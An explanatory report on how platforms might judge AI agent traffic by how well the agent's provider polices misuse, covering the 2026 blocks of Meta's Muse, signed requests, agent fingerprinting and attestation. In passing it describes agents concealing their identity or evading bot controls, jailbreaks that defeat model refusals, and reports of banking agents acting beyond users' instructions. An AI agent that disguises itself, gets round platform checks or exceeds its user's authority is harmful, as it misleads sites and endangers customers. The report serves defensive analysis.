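# How platforms should treat AI agent traffic from providers with weak abuse controls

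## What is agent traffic, and who answers for it?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model decides on and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing or buying, for a person or organisation. Agent traffic consists of the requests that these programs send to websites and online services. Websites have long received automated traffic, such as requests from search engine programs that copy pages. An agent, however, usually acts for one customer, often inside that customer's account, and may spend the customer's money. Such agents reached a wide public in 2026. Users downloaded Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States in September, more than 730,000 times within five days, according to Deutscher's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (2026).

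A platform, meaning a website or service that receives agent traffic, has to decide what to let agents do. It can judge each request on its own, or it can also consider the company that provides the agent, and trust that company's traffic less or refuse it if the company does little to stop misuse. Provider-level trust means treating a request better or worse partly because of who provides the agent. Email services, browser makers, card networks and phone companies already judge intermediaries this way. Whether platforms should do the same with AI companies depends partly on who, between the user and the platform, can see misuse and who can stop it.

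### One purchase, link by link

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a child's car seat for under $200 and have it sent to her home. She knows what she asked for and will see what arrives, but she probably does not watch each click. She can set a spending limit, require her approval before the agent places the order, or revoke the agent's access. She may also be committing fraud herself, for example by having the agent pay with a stolen card.

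The agent operator is the company or person that runs the agent product. It holds the user's account, receives her full instruction and can keep a record of all her other requests. It can decline the task, require confirmation before paying, or close her account. But it tends not to learn about problems that emerge later. When a cardholder disputes the charge weeks later, the shop finds out, but nobody has to tell the operator.

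The model provider is the company that runs the AI model the operator uses. At each step of a task, the operator's software sends the model the current state of the page, and the model returns the next action, such as clicking on the basket. The provider can therefore inspect the whole task as it unfolds, train the model to refuse certain requests, and refuse or cut off operators that cause trouble. One company may be both operator and provider. When a start-up builds on another company's model, though, the provider may see only the start-up's account and not the start-up's individual users, which makes it hard to pick out a single fraudster. When an operator downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, no model provider can cut anyone off.

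Someone also has to host the agent's browser. Muse runs in a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer, on Meta's cloud. Comet, from the AI company Perplexity, is a browser that users install on their own computers. A host can see which sites a session visits, limit the number of sessions, or end one. The host's choices also affect what the shop can observe, because a request from a data centre looks different from one sent over a home connection.

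Before the request reaches the shop, it may pass through a traffic-filtering company that screens visitors for the shop. The company can see the network address, the technical details the browser sends about itself, and the timing of the requests, and it can compare these across all the sites it protects. It cannot see the user's instruction. It can let the request through, slow it down, require proof that a human is present, or block it.

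The last party is the shop, which has the login, the basket, the delivery address and the card, and will hear about any dispute. It can cancel the order or close the customer's account. It is the relying party, so it must decide whether to act on another organisation's assurance, in this case the implied assurance that a real customer wants this car seat. Often it does not know that another organisation is involved. Meta's Muse, for example, browses the web as its user's own activity (Manic, 2026, *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*), and only one of Meta's two documents on the product, the engineering post, discloses this.

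The operator and the model provider have the best view of what a user intends, but they exchange very little information with the shop, which has the best view of the damage.

### What a provider can do about misuse, and why it may not

Abuse controls are what a provider does to prevent, detect and stop misuse. Both operators and model providers can have them. One control is checking customers: a provider might ask for a verified business identity before it lets a new account run hundreds of agents at once. Models can also refuse harmful tasks, such as filling in fifty sign-up forms under fifty invented names. Providers can monitor tasks as they run or afterwards. Meta's Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, that reviews sensitive actions such as online purchases and keeps card numbers and account credentials out of Muse's direct reach. Providers can then ban users caught by monitoring, such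 as someone whose agent tries one stolen card after another. Finally, providers can handle complaints from outside. A shop that reports a run of fraudulent orders needs an address to write to and someone who will trace the orders to an account and act.

Controls that protect a provider's own customers differ from controls that protect everyone else. Sentinel is clearly useful when a Muse goes wrong and is about to misuse its owner's card, but it is unclear from Deutscher's description of the design whether it would stop an owner who set out to cheat the shop.

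The distinction matters because a provider has a commercial reason to look after its customers and much less reason to look after strangers. Economists call a cost that one party's choices impose on others an externality, and weak abuse controls are a fairly clear example. The provider saves on reviewers' wages, keeps the fees of users it would otherwise have banned, and avoids annoying honest users with checks and mistaken suspensions. Platforms pay for the disputed charges and for removing spam and fake accounts.

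As an invented example, suppose that a provider's agents place a million orders a month, that 0.5 per cent of them involve stolen cards, and that each of those costs a shop $80. Shops then lose $400,000 a month. A monitoring team that catches half of the fraud would save the shops $200,000 a month and cost the provider $100,000. The saving exceeds the cost, but the provider would receive none of it and would be $100,000 a month worse off. If the losses fall evenly on 4,000 shops, each loses $100 a month, which is too little for any of them to investigate. If shops refuse the provider's agents, and this threatens to cost the provider more than $100,000 a month in lost subscriptions, the team pays for itself.

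It is far less clear how much platforms lose to the misuse of agents. The most striking public case is a criminal campaign that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described in September 2026. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that three open-source AI agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. The case shows what criminals can do with agents, but it is weaker evidence about lax providers, because anyone can run open-source agents without opening an account with the company that wrote them.

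### Three questions for a platform

"Is this a bot?" is the question that traffic filters exist to answer, and they answer it from technical signs. "What is it doing?" calls for a look at the session itself: reading a price list, opening an account, moving money. "Does its provider police misuse?" is a question about a company's habits, and no single request contains the answer. A platform has to gather it over time, and it needs attribution first, meaning that it must work out which operator or provider a request came from. (Some operators now help by sending signed requests, which carry a cryptographic signature that shows the sender.)

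Whether a visitor is automated, whether the platform wants its business, and whether it will cause harm are separate questions. Meta has an agreement with Walmart that lets Muse shop there, yet agents have run into human-verification prompts on Walmart's site, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report. The filter challenged them for being automated, although Walmart had already decided that it wanted the customer. A careful provider's agent can still misread a page and order forty car seats, while a careless provider's agents will mostly act for honest shoppers.

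The provider question matters when an agent's conduct on a single site doesn't reveal abuse. A new forum account looks harmless, even if the same user has had an agent open one on each of five hundred forums. Only a party that can see activity across sites can detect this, and the operator is the obvious candidate.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

Platforms began to refuse agents in large numbers within weeks of Muse's release. Late on Sunday 20 September, Amazon told users that it had blocked Muse from its store. It cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to exclude Amazon's store from Muse, that Meta declined, and that Amazon is also working to keep out agents from Google and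 OpenAI.

Banks followed in October. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors on the 13th that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and for the bank. Charles Schwab, the brokerage, disclosed its own block two days later. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reported that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the traffic at 30 to 50 attempted logins a week from a given agent. That is very little for a firm of Schwab's size. Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley set limits too, according to *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access to customer* (Sunil, 2026). By 28 October, several of Canada's largest banks had banned agents such as Muse and others were starting to limit them, according to Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears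 grow* (2026). RBC and BMO were among the banks that would not let outside agents into online banking.

In mid-October, The Verge reported on websites restricting AI agents, in an article that Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length. Delta Air Lines was stopping agents from booking tickets for users, and Yelp admitted only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Users reported that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, though neither report establishes that the company did this deliberately. In *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) lists being mistaken for a scraper among the ordinary reasons an agent is blocked.

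Other firms chose to allow agents. Robinhood, a brokerage, announced in May that customers could connect outside agents that trade and make card purchases without approval for each transaction. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to AI assistants in August, but users must approve trades and the assistants cannot make payments or withdrawals. Shopify opened its network of storefronts to agents.

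*Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026), summarizing an article in The Verge, reports that Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a business that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. Meta also signed up willing retailers, including Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok agent, mused about starting a competitor to Amazon. The most substantial response came on 6 October, when Meta, Walmart, the payments company Stripe and the customer-service start-up Sierra announced an open protocol for agents that deal with businesses. Bret Taylor, who leads the effort, said it would let companies tell bots from people and see what agents do on their sites, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*. OpenAI, whose board Taylor chairs, had not joined, and neither had Anthropic.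 The protocol, as Taylor described it, would not by itself show a shop whether the company behind an agent bans fraudsters.

### The reasons platforms gave

The banks gave security as their reason, but their specific concerns differed. JPMorgan objects to agents that obtain customers' banking credentials and log in with them. Schwab lets AI models connect through channels it controls but does not let them move money. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account, and said the bank was working out who would be liable for payments that an AI authorises. The background to these concerns was an Axios report that banks had detected agents inside customer accounts that appeared to act beyond their users' instructions. The evidence is thin. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks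 Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its own platforms.

Amazon objected in particular that Muse did not identify itself. Amazon's terms require an agent to do so in a line of text sent with each request. In Bishop's report, Amazon described the result as "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". A website can publish a file, robots.txt, that lists by name the automated visitors it wants to stay away. Because Muse gave no name, Amazon could not list it there and relied on its Conditions of Use instead, as Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Amazon had already sued Perplexity on similar grounds, alleging among other things that it passed off Comet's agent as Google Chrome, according to the complaint quoted on the blog Educated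 Guesswork. In August, however, an appeals court lifted the order that Amazon had won in that case, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, report.

Companies seldom give commercial reasons for restricting agents. Yelp is the exception, since its demand for payment can hardly be anything but commercial. For Amazon, a commercial motive is a reasonable inference. Its advertising business brought in $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the product skips the sponsored listings. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) treats the dispute as one over who owns the customer relationship when an agent does the buying. Banks have a commercial stake too. According to Sunil, the Financial Times reported that they worry about agents moving customers' idle cash into accounts that pay more. That would cost the banks money,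 but it may be exactly what customers want an agent to do.

In the statements reported between September and early November 2026, no platform said it refused a provider's agents because the provider had poor safeguards against misuse. The banks fear that honest customers' agents will go wrong or leak their passwords. Amazon's complaint is about disclosure and access to account pages. Neither the banks nor Amazon accused Meta, or anyone else, of failing to ban users who commit fraud. The bans were also mostly blanket ones, which treat careful and careless providers alike.

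The closest thing to provider-level trust is the access that banks still permit. Citigroup lets customers share read-only account data with "certain Citi-approved open banking providers", firms that fetch account data with the customer's consent. Schwab gives Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors read-only access and offers independent advisers a $4,800 credit towards Claude's enterprise plans, which are reputed to have better security controls than Anthropic's other plans. Both firms have chosen which companies to let in. But the controls that the enterprise plans are reputed to have protect the advisers' own data, and a company can do that very well while doing little about customers who misuse its agents on other people's websites.

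## Can a platform tell which provider an agent comes from?

A platform can identify the operator behind an agent fairly reliably if the operator wants to be known. Otherwise it has to infer the source from technical traces, which works very well in laboratory tests but is less certain to work on a live site. Either way, it rarely learns which company's model chose the agent's actions.

### Names and network addresses

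When a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text that names the browser, such as Chrome on Windows. Sites use this line to sort visitors, but any program can put any name in it. Even an honest agent may have reason to send an ordinary browser's name. Many agents drive Chromium, the open-source browser that underlies Chrome, and may need to identify themselves as Chromium for pages to display properly, as Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

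Network addresses are harder to fake, because the site sends its reply to the address. But an address identifies a network, and the company that owns the network often doesn't run the agent. Operators commonly rent servers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and publishes them as its own. The operator may also publish those addresses as its agent's, but there is little to tie that list to the operator. An operator could buy a dedicated block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. When an agent runs on a customer's laptop, its requests come from the customer's home connection.

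An operator could also agree on a password with each website. That works for a few partners but not for every site an agent might visit.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a cryptographic signature. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. Meunier of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major of Google wrote the group's current draft.

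The operator first generates a key pair, two linked numbers called the private key and the public key. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute signatures. Anyone who has the public key can check that a signature matches a particular text, but cannot produce a new one. The operator publishes the public key in a file called the key directory, at a fixed address on its own domain. A site that fetches the file over an encrypted connection can verify which domain served it, which ties the key to that domain.

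For each request, the operator's software then signs a short list of items. The list must include the name of the site the agent is contacting and the address of the key directory. It can also include the page and the method, meaning whether the agent is fetching or sending something. The software adds the signature's creation and expiry times. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

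Suppose operator.example runs the agent shopping for a car seat, and the agent asks shop.example for its list of seats at 10:00 UTC on 2 November 2026. The request would contain the following, slightly simplified.

| Part of the request | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request line | GET /car-seats, sent to shop.example | Asks the shop for one page |
| Signature-Agent | operator.example | Tells the shop where to find the operator's keys |
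| Signature-Input | method, site name, page, Signature-Agent | Lists the items that the signature covers |
| created | 1793613600 | 10:00:00, counted in seconds from the start of 1970 |
| expires | 1793613900 | 10:05:00 |
| keyid | a fingerprint of the public key | Picks out one key from the directory |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Marks what the signature is for |
| Signature | a string of 88 characters | The result of signing the listed items with the private key |

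The shop, or the company that filters its traffic, reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the directory at operator.example, unless it already has a recent copy. It finds the key with the matching fingerprint, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the times. The check fails if someone changed the page or the site name in transit.

A site that checks the signature may find it valid or invalid, or may be unable to decide, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an undecided result as one signal among others, not as a pass or a forgery. A site can log, slow down, allow or block a verified operator by its directory address, much as it now does with network addresses.

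The protection a signature gives depends on what the operator signs. If the operator signs only the required items, anyone who obtains a copy of the signature could reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. In the example, the copy would work for one page for five minutes. The signature covers the body of a request, which at checkout would hold the order, only if the operator adds a digest (a short code computed from the body) and signs that too. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A shop that wanted to rely on signatures for purchases would probably have to require the signed digest.

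The operator also can't cancel a stolen key quickly. It can delete the key from the directory, but each site accepts the key until the site next refreshes its copy of the directory.

### Who signs

The standard is unfinished. Under the charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the group was due to send its technical specifications for final review in April 2026. Instead, it published its first version of the draft in September, replacing versions that its authors had circulated themselves. The group's version lapses in March 2027 unless renewed.

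Some companies have already begun signing their agents' requests. Cloudflare announced its first group of "signed agents" in August 2025: ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), and Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which both host remote browsers for other companies' agents (Lee, *The age of agents*). Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse for failing to identify itself. Meta did not announce the change, and few requests carried a signature by the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that do not take part: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source tools Browser Use and Skyvern.

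A platform can infer very little from a missing signature. People's browsers do not sign their requests, so a shop that refused all unsigned requests would turn away its human customers. An operator that expects to be blocked can therefore leave its requests unsigned and blend into the rest of the traffic. It has a commercial reason to sign only if platforms treat signed agents better than unknown visitors.

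### What a signature leaves out

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed certain parts of a request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the user authorised the request. They also do not try to stop an operator from abandoning one address and setting up another. This is a form of the fresh-identity problem, in which a sender with a bad record can easily return under a new name. The protocol is for honest operators that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next. A platform can attach a record of misuse to such an operator, but a new address with no record could belong to a start-up or to a company that has just been banned.

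The working group has deliberately left the judgement of operators to others. Its charter rules out "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots", along with authenticating the end user, defining a vocabulary for what bots intend, and telling unsigned bots from people. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, complains that the web is building a way to know who is at the door that will not help a site decide whether to open it. That is fair as a description, but a platform that wants to keep a record of an operator's conduct needs a stable name to file it under. (Cloudflare does vet the bots it lists as verified, under a programme of its own.)

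The signature may also name the wrong company for this purpose. Under Cloudflare's definition of a signed agent, the infrastructure or remote-browser company that the agent uses provides the signature. Browserbase provides browsers to many AI companies, so its signature could cover both a careful operator's shopping agent and a careless operator's spam. The draft partly addresses this by allowing a request to carry two signatures, one from the agent's operator and one from the browser host, which the site checks separately. If both are valid, the site knows that the host forwarded a request the operator had signed, but not that the operator had authorised the host to act for it.

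Neither signature identifies the model provider. A companion proposal, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), would let operators publish each agent's name, contact address, purpose and expected rate of requests. A shop could use the contact address to report fraud. But almost every field is optional, and there is no field for the model that the agent uses. When the operator is also the model provider, as with ChatGPT agent, a platform can infer the provider from the operator. When a start-up builds on another company's model, only those two companies know unless one of them discloses it.

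Sites have not been able to see the individual users behind an agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents this as the central difficulty, because one agent acts for many people. Sites can now act against one account behind a shared agent through a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for the account, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Such a code would let a shop block one fraudster without blocking the operator's other customers, if the operator assigns the codes honestly and does not give a banned user a new one. A coalition whose members are not public is taking related work to the IETF.

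### Recognising agents that do not sign

In studies published in 2026, two research teams tried to identify agents from the traces they leave. Each built a website, recorded how agents and people used it, and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort new sessions into known categories.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six agent systems in *Whose Agent Are You?*. Three were the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The other three were the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, which all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent visited the same seven pages 30 times with the same instructions. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional web crawlers ran 30 times each. The researchers recorded the timing of requests, how each visitor set up its encrypted connection, the technical details sent with each request, and behaviour on the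 page, such as typing and mouse movement.

The classifier correctly identified every agent session and every human session from behaviour alone. Its accuracy was 86 per cent using only timing, 82 per cent using only request details and 77 per cent using only connection set-up. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked almost identical at the network level, and the classifier never recognised Gemini from connection or request details alone.

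A live site would also have to decide quickly. In the researchers' tests, the classifier's F1 score was just above 0.6 after three requests. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names a category with how much of that category it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The result is far better than chance with this many categories, but it is a poor basis for refusing a customer.

The 100 per cent figure excludes the crawlers, which do not interact with pages and so leave no behaviour to analyse, though network traces identified them almost perfectly. For each test the researchers trained the classifier on 29 runs and tried it on the thirtieth, so it was never tested on an unfamiliar page, task or agent version. To protect their privacy, the 30 people all used the researchers' laptop, which may have produced some of the patterns that looked human in the network traces. Kang and colleagues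 removed the features most likely to reveal the machine, to check whether the classifier was recognising machines instead of agents. The combined score stayed perfect, but only because of the behavioural data.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger test with more realistic tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum). They ran 1,000 trials with each of seven agents (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) and compared them with 56 undergraduates who used their own computers. The browser's technical characteristics alone gave an F1 of 0.82, behaviour alone gave 0.999, and combining the two produced no errors.

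On tasks the classifier had not trained on, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 with behaviour alone, depending on the task, but was 0.93 to 0.97 with both kinds of evidence. These are probably the most useful results in either study for a platform, since real sites differ from one another and change often.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent all seven agents to the site. The controls stopped only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. The paper's own classifier detected all seven, but it had been trained on those same agents on that same site, and Wang and colleagues did not test Cloudflare's paid products. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, and they think the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself, so it may have depended little on detection. Yet ChatGPT Agent, which was among Cloudflare's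 first signed agents, still finished its tasks.

Neither study shows how many real customers a classifier would mistake for agents. Wang and colleagues collected 546 human sessions and held back about 109 for testing. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero errors in 109 sessions is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a shop with a million human visits a day would mislabel 10,000 of them. The participants were students at one university, who may type and scroll differently from older customers or people who use screen readers.

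Both classifiers can also name only the agents they were trained on, so neither could name an agent from a company that neither team studied. The classifiers recognise software, which does not always reveal a responsible company. Identifying a session as ChatGPT Agent identifies OpenAI, but identifying it as Browser Use shows only which free tool someone downloaded, not who that person is or whose model they connected to it. Half of the agents in Kang and colleagues' study were tools like Browser Use.

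### Agents that run on the user's own machine

Comet, Atlas and Claude for Chrome run in a browser on the customer's computer, so their requests come from an ordinary home connection, often in a session the customer has already logged in to. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use had the same browser characteristics when they ran on the same Mac, because those characteristics came mostly from the Mac. Cloudflare's controls stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's own servers, but the agents on the local machine kept running.

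In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that such agents may be indistinguishable from the customer. The laboratory results suggest that this is a little too pessimistic, at least about today's agents, but behaviour takes time to observe. The performance of Wang and colleagues' combined classifier levelled off after about a minute, by which time a visitor may well have logged in or placed an order. Loosemore recommends that services also limit consequential actions, whoever appears to be taking them, for instance with spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the customer.

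Signing is also harder when agents run on customers' computers. An operator that put the same private key on millions of machines could not expect it to stay secret. It could sign requests on its own servers instead, but it would then have to see each request before it was sent, which customers may not welcome.

### Agents that change models, and models without a provider

An operator can use one company's model for planning and another's for clicking, or switch suppliers overnight, without changing its signature. The traces may not change much either. Kang and colleagues' classifier distinguished the three open-source frameworks in their study even though all three ran on the same model, which suggests that it was responding to the framework. The researchers did not test whether the same framework leaves different traces when it runs on different models.

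This leaves a gap in any scheme that judges model providers directly. Suppose a provider cuts off an operator whose users commit fraud, and the operator moves to a laxer provider. Platforms that receive its traffic would see the same operator name and roughly the same behaviour. They could notice that the fraud continued, but they could not credit the first provider for acting or blame the second for taking the business. For most purposes, the operator is therefore the party a platform can realistically judge, and its choice of model provider counts as one of its abuse controls.

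No provider can cut off people who download an open model and run it themselves, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A company that runs an open model for paying customers can still check and ban them, and a platform can hold that company responsible as the operator. If a fraudster runs the model at home, the platform has no intermediary to judge and has to judge the agent by its conduct during the session.

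### Proving which model is running

Attestation would close part of this gap. An attestation is a signed statement about the software a machine is running, which another party can check before it acts. The Singapore Consensus calls for research on infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace their actions, and on tools to trace the origin of harmful open models. It also lists traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. These are priorities for researchers and developers rather than tools that platforms can deploy now.

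*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a design in which each organisation issues its agents digital certificates, which other organisations can verify once they have exchanged public keys. An agent's credentials can also record its approved model, its approved tools and a fingerprint of its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The agent's host sends a signed report of what the agent is currently running with every request. The receiving organisation compares the report with the approved record and refuses the request if they differ.

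The researchers tested the idea in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack, five agent models and usually 75 trials per attack. Attestation raised the share of attacks stopped from 0 to 100 per cent when an attacker secretly replaced the approved model with another, and from 27 to 100 per cent when the system prompt was altered. All the checks together raised the share of attacks stopped from 43 to 84 per cent and added about 174 millionths of a second to each request.

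The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because in the simulation the program that ran the agents also checked them, by comparing the model in use with the one on record. The results do not come from the version with signed reports between organisations, which is a separate software package. A more serious problem for a platform is that the report comes from the machine that hosts the agent, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system cannot detect a false report from a compromised host. An operator that wanted to hide its choice of model would control both the host and the certificates, so the platform would have to trust the operator's own report.

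Tamper-resistant hardware could make false reports harder, but Nguyen and Husain did not build that part. The model provider might also sign the request to confirm its involvement, since the Web Bot Auth draft allows several signatures on one request. But the provider currently never sees the web request that the operator's software makes from the model's instruction. The provider and operator would have to redesign that exchange before the provider could sign anything useful to a shop. If the operator ran an open model on its own machines, no provider could add a signature, and the shop would have to judge the operator alone.

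## How can a platform tell that a provider's abuse controls are weak?

Once a platform can identify the company behind agent traffic, it can keep a record on that company. It cannot see most abuse controls, because providers monitor tasks and ban users inside their own systems. The platform has to judge those controls by the abuse that reaches it, how the provider handles complaints, and what the provider and outside testers publish. These sources can describe different companies, because a platform's own records usually cover the agent operator named on the request, while safeguard tests and safety ratings mostly cover model providers.

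### Abuse on the platform itself

A shop's most direct evidence is how many of every 10,000 sessions it receives from a provider's agents are abusive. It needs the total number of sessions as well as the count of abusive ones, because a large provider with better controls can still send more fraud than a small one. The choice of total also matters, as these invented figures for one month at one shop illustrate.

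| Provider | Sessions | Orders | Confirmed frauds | Frauds per 10,000 sessions | Frauds per 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 400 | 2 | 40 |
| B | 50,000 | 40,000 | 60 | 12 | 15 |
| C | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Provider A sends by far the most fraud. B's fraud rate per session is six times A's, but A's rate per order is higher than B's because most of A's users send their agents to compare prices and buy nothing. Card fraud is better measured per order, since a session that only reads prices gives no opportunity for it. Forum spam would be measured per post or per new account instead.

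Provider C's clean record is weak evidence of a low fraud rate. By the usual rule of thumb, a provider with no frauds in 500 orders could still have a true rate as high as 60 per 10,000, which is worse than A's. At this volume, C would need four clean months before the shop could be fairly confident that C's rate was below B's.

The counts can also mislead. Disputes lag behind orders, so the latest month always looks too clean, and a fast-growing provider looks cleanest because most of its orders are recent. The shop can correct for this by comparing orders of the same age. It will also find more fraud where it looks hardest, so if it reviews every order from a provider it already distrusts and one in a hundred from the others, the figures will tend to confirm its suspicion.

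Platforms sometimes can't tell whether a person or an agent was acting in a session. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (Lee and Elmore, August 2026) describes what Cloudflare learned from Precursor, a tool that watches visitors' behaviour throughout a session. In one 24-hour period, Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 sites. Control often passed from a person to an agent and back within one visit, and suspicious behaviour often began partway through. If an agent fills the basket and its user then types in a stolen card number, a shop that labels whole sessions will blame the agent's provider for the user's fraud.

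### Complaints and customer checks

A platform can measure how quickly a provider responds to complaints. Suppose a shop reports 40 accounts that paid with stolen cards, supplies the evidence, and checks a week later which are still placing orders. If 30 are, the provider is either not reading complaints or not acting on them. The shop can only do this if the provider gives it a stable code for each account. Without one, it can watch whether fraud from that provider falls, but that test is much slower and noisier.

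The useful measures of a provider's abuse controls are how many well-documented complaints end with the abuse stopping and how many accounts the provider restores on appeal. Response speed alone is easy to fake, because a provider can acknowledge every complaint automatically within a minute and do nothing. It could also respond quickly by banning everyone a shop names, including honest users the shop accused by mistake. The complaints counted need to be well documented because even a careful provider may fail to act on one that contains only a time and a network address, which is often too little to trace an account.

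A provider may also give a large retailer better service than a small forum because it wants the retailer's business. Small sites therefore learn little from a large retailer's experience, and each has too few cases to judge the provider for itself. Pooling complaints would help, and a traffic-filtering company that serves many sites is well placed to do it.

A platform can partly assess a provider's customer checks from outside by opening an account and seeing what the provider asks for. A fraudster can replace an email address for almost nothing, but a verified business identity is more expensive to replace. The platform can also see how many agents a new account may run on its first day. From this it can judge how easily a banned user could return, but not how well the provider applies its rules to other people or how many of its customers signed up with stolen identities. The strictest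 provider is not necessarily the best, because demanding more documents also shuts out honest people who lack them.

### What providers publish about misuse

Some providers publish reports on the misuse they have found and the users they have banned. These reports are good evidence that a provider is looking for misuse, but a poor basis for ranking providers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on the answers. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts had evaded its restrictions on a large scale. A platform that scored providers on publicly known failures would mark Anthropic down for this, but not a provider that had the same problem and had never looked for it. Penalising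 providers for the bans they announce would also give them a reason to announce fewer.

The figure of 24,000 is also hard to interpret without a total. A platform would learn more from the number of active accounts, the share of bans that began with the provider's own monitoring rather than an outside complaint, and the usual time between an account's first misuse and its ban. Providers could publish these figures without revealing how their detection works.

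No shop could have found the 24,000 accounts in its own records, because they put questions to a model and never needed to visit a shop. The same is true of a user who has a model write malware or draft scam letters. A platform sees only the fraud and spam that reach its own site, so a provider can have a clean record there while its users do serious harm elsewhere. This may not matter much to a shop deciding whether to accept an order. It matters more to a platform that wants to know whether a provider protects people who aren't its users, or that wants warning of abuse before it arrives.

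### Outside tests and ratings

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These are techniques that defeat a model's refusals across a range of harmful requests. A pass or fail result would therefore not distinguish one provider from another, but the effort required to break the models varied a good deal. For requests about biological misuse, the testers needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

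That is a meaningful measure of how much work a provider has put into its refusals, but not of its fraud controls. A model can recognise that a question about making a pathogen is dangerous, but it has much less evidence to judge by when a user asks it to buy a car seat with a card that happens to be stolen. Catching that fraud takes account monitoring, which refusal tests do not measure. The results also apply only to one version of one model, and an operator may add its own safeguards around that model.

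Ratings are broader. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on a US-style GPA scale. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 2.67 and OpenAI 2.31 (both C+), and Google DeepMind scored 2.08 (C). xAI (1.17), Z.ai (1.12), Meta (1.10) and DeepSeek (1.02) all received a D, and Alibaba Cloud came last with 0.98.

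The index grades companies in six areas, including how they assess risks, how they govern themselves and how they plan to control much more capable systems, but none of the areas covers how they handle complaints from websites. Meta's D could reflect a general neglect of abuse, but a shop can't tell from the grade whether Meta lets fraudsters keep using Muse. A company can also raise its grade by publishing more policies without changing the traffic a shop receives. Ratings and refusal tests seem most useful for deciding which providers to examine more closely.

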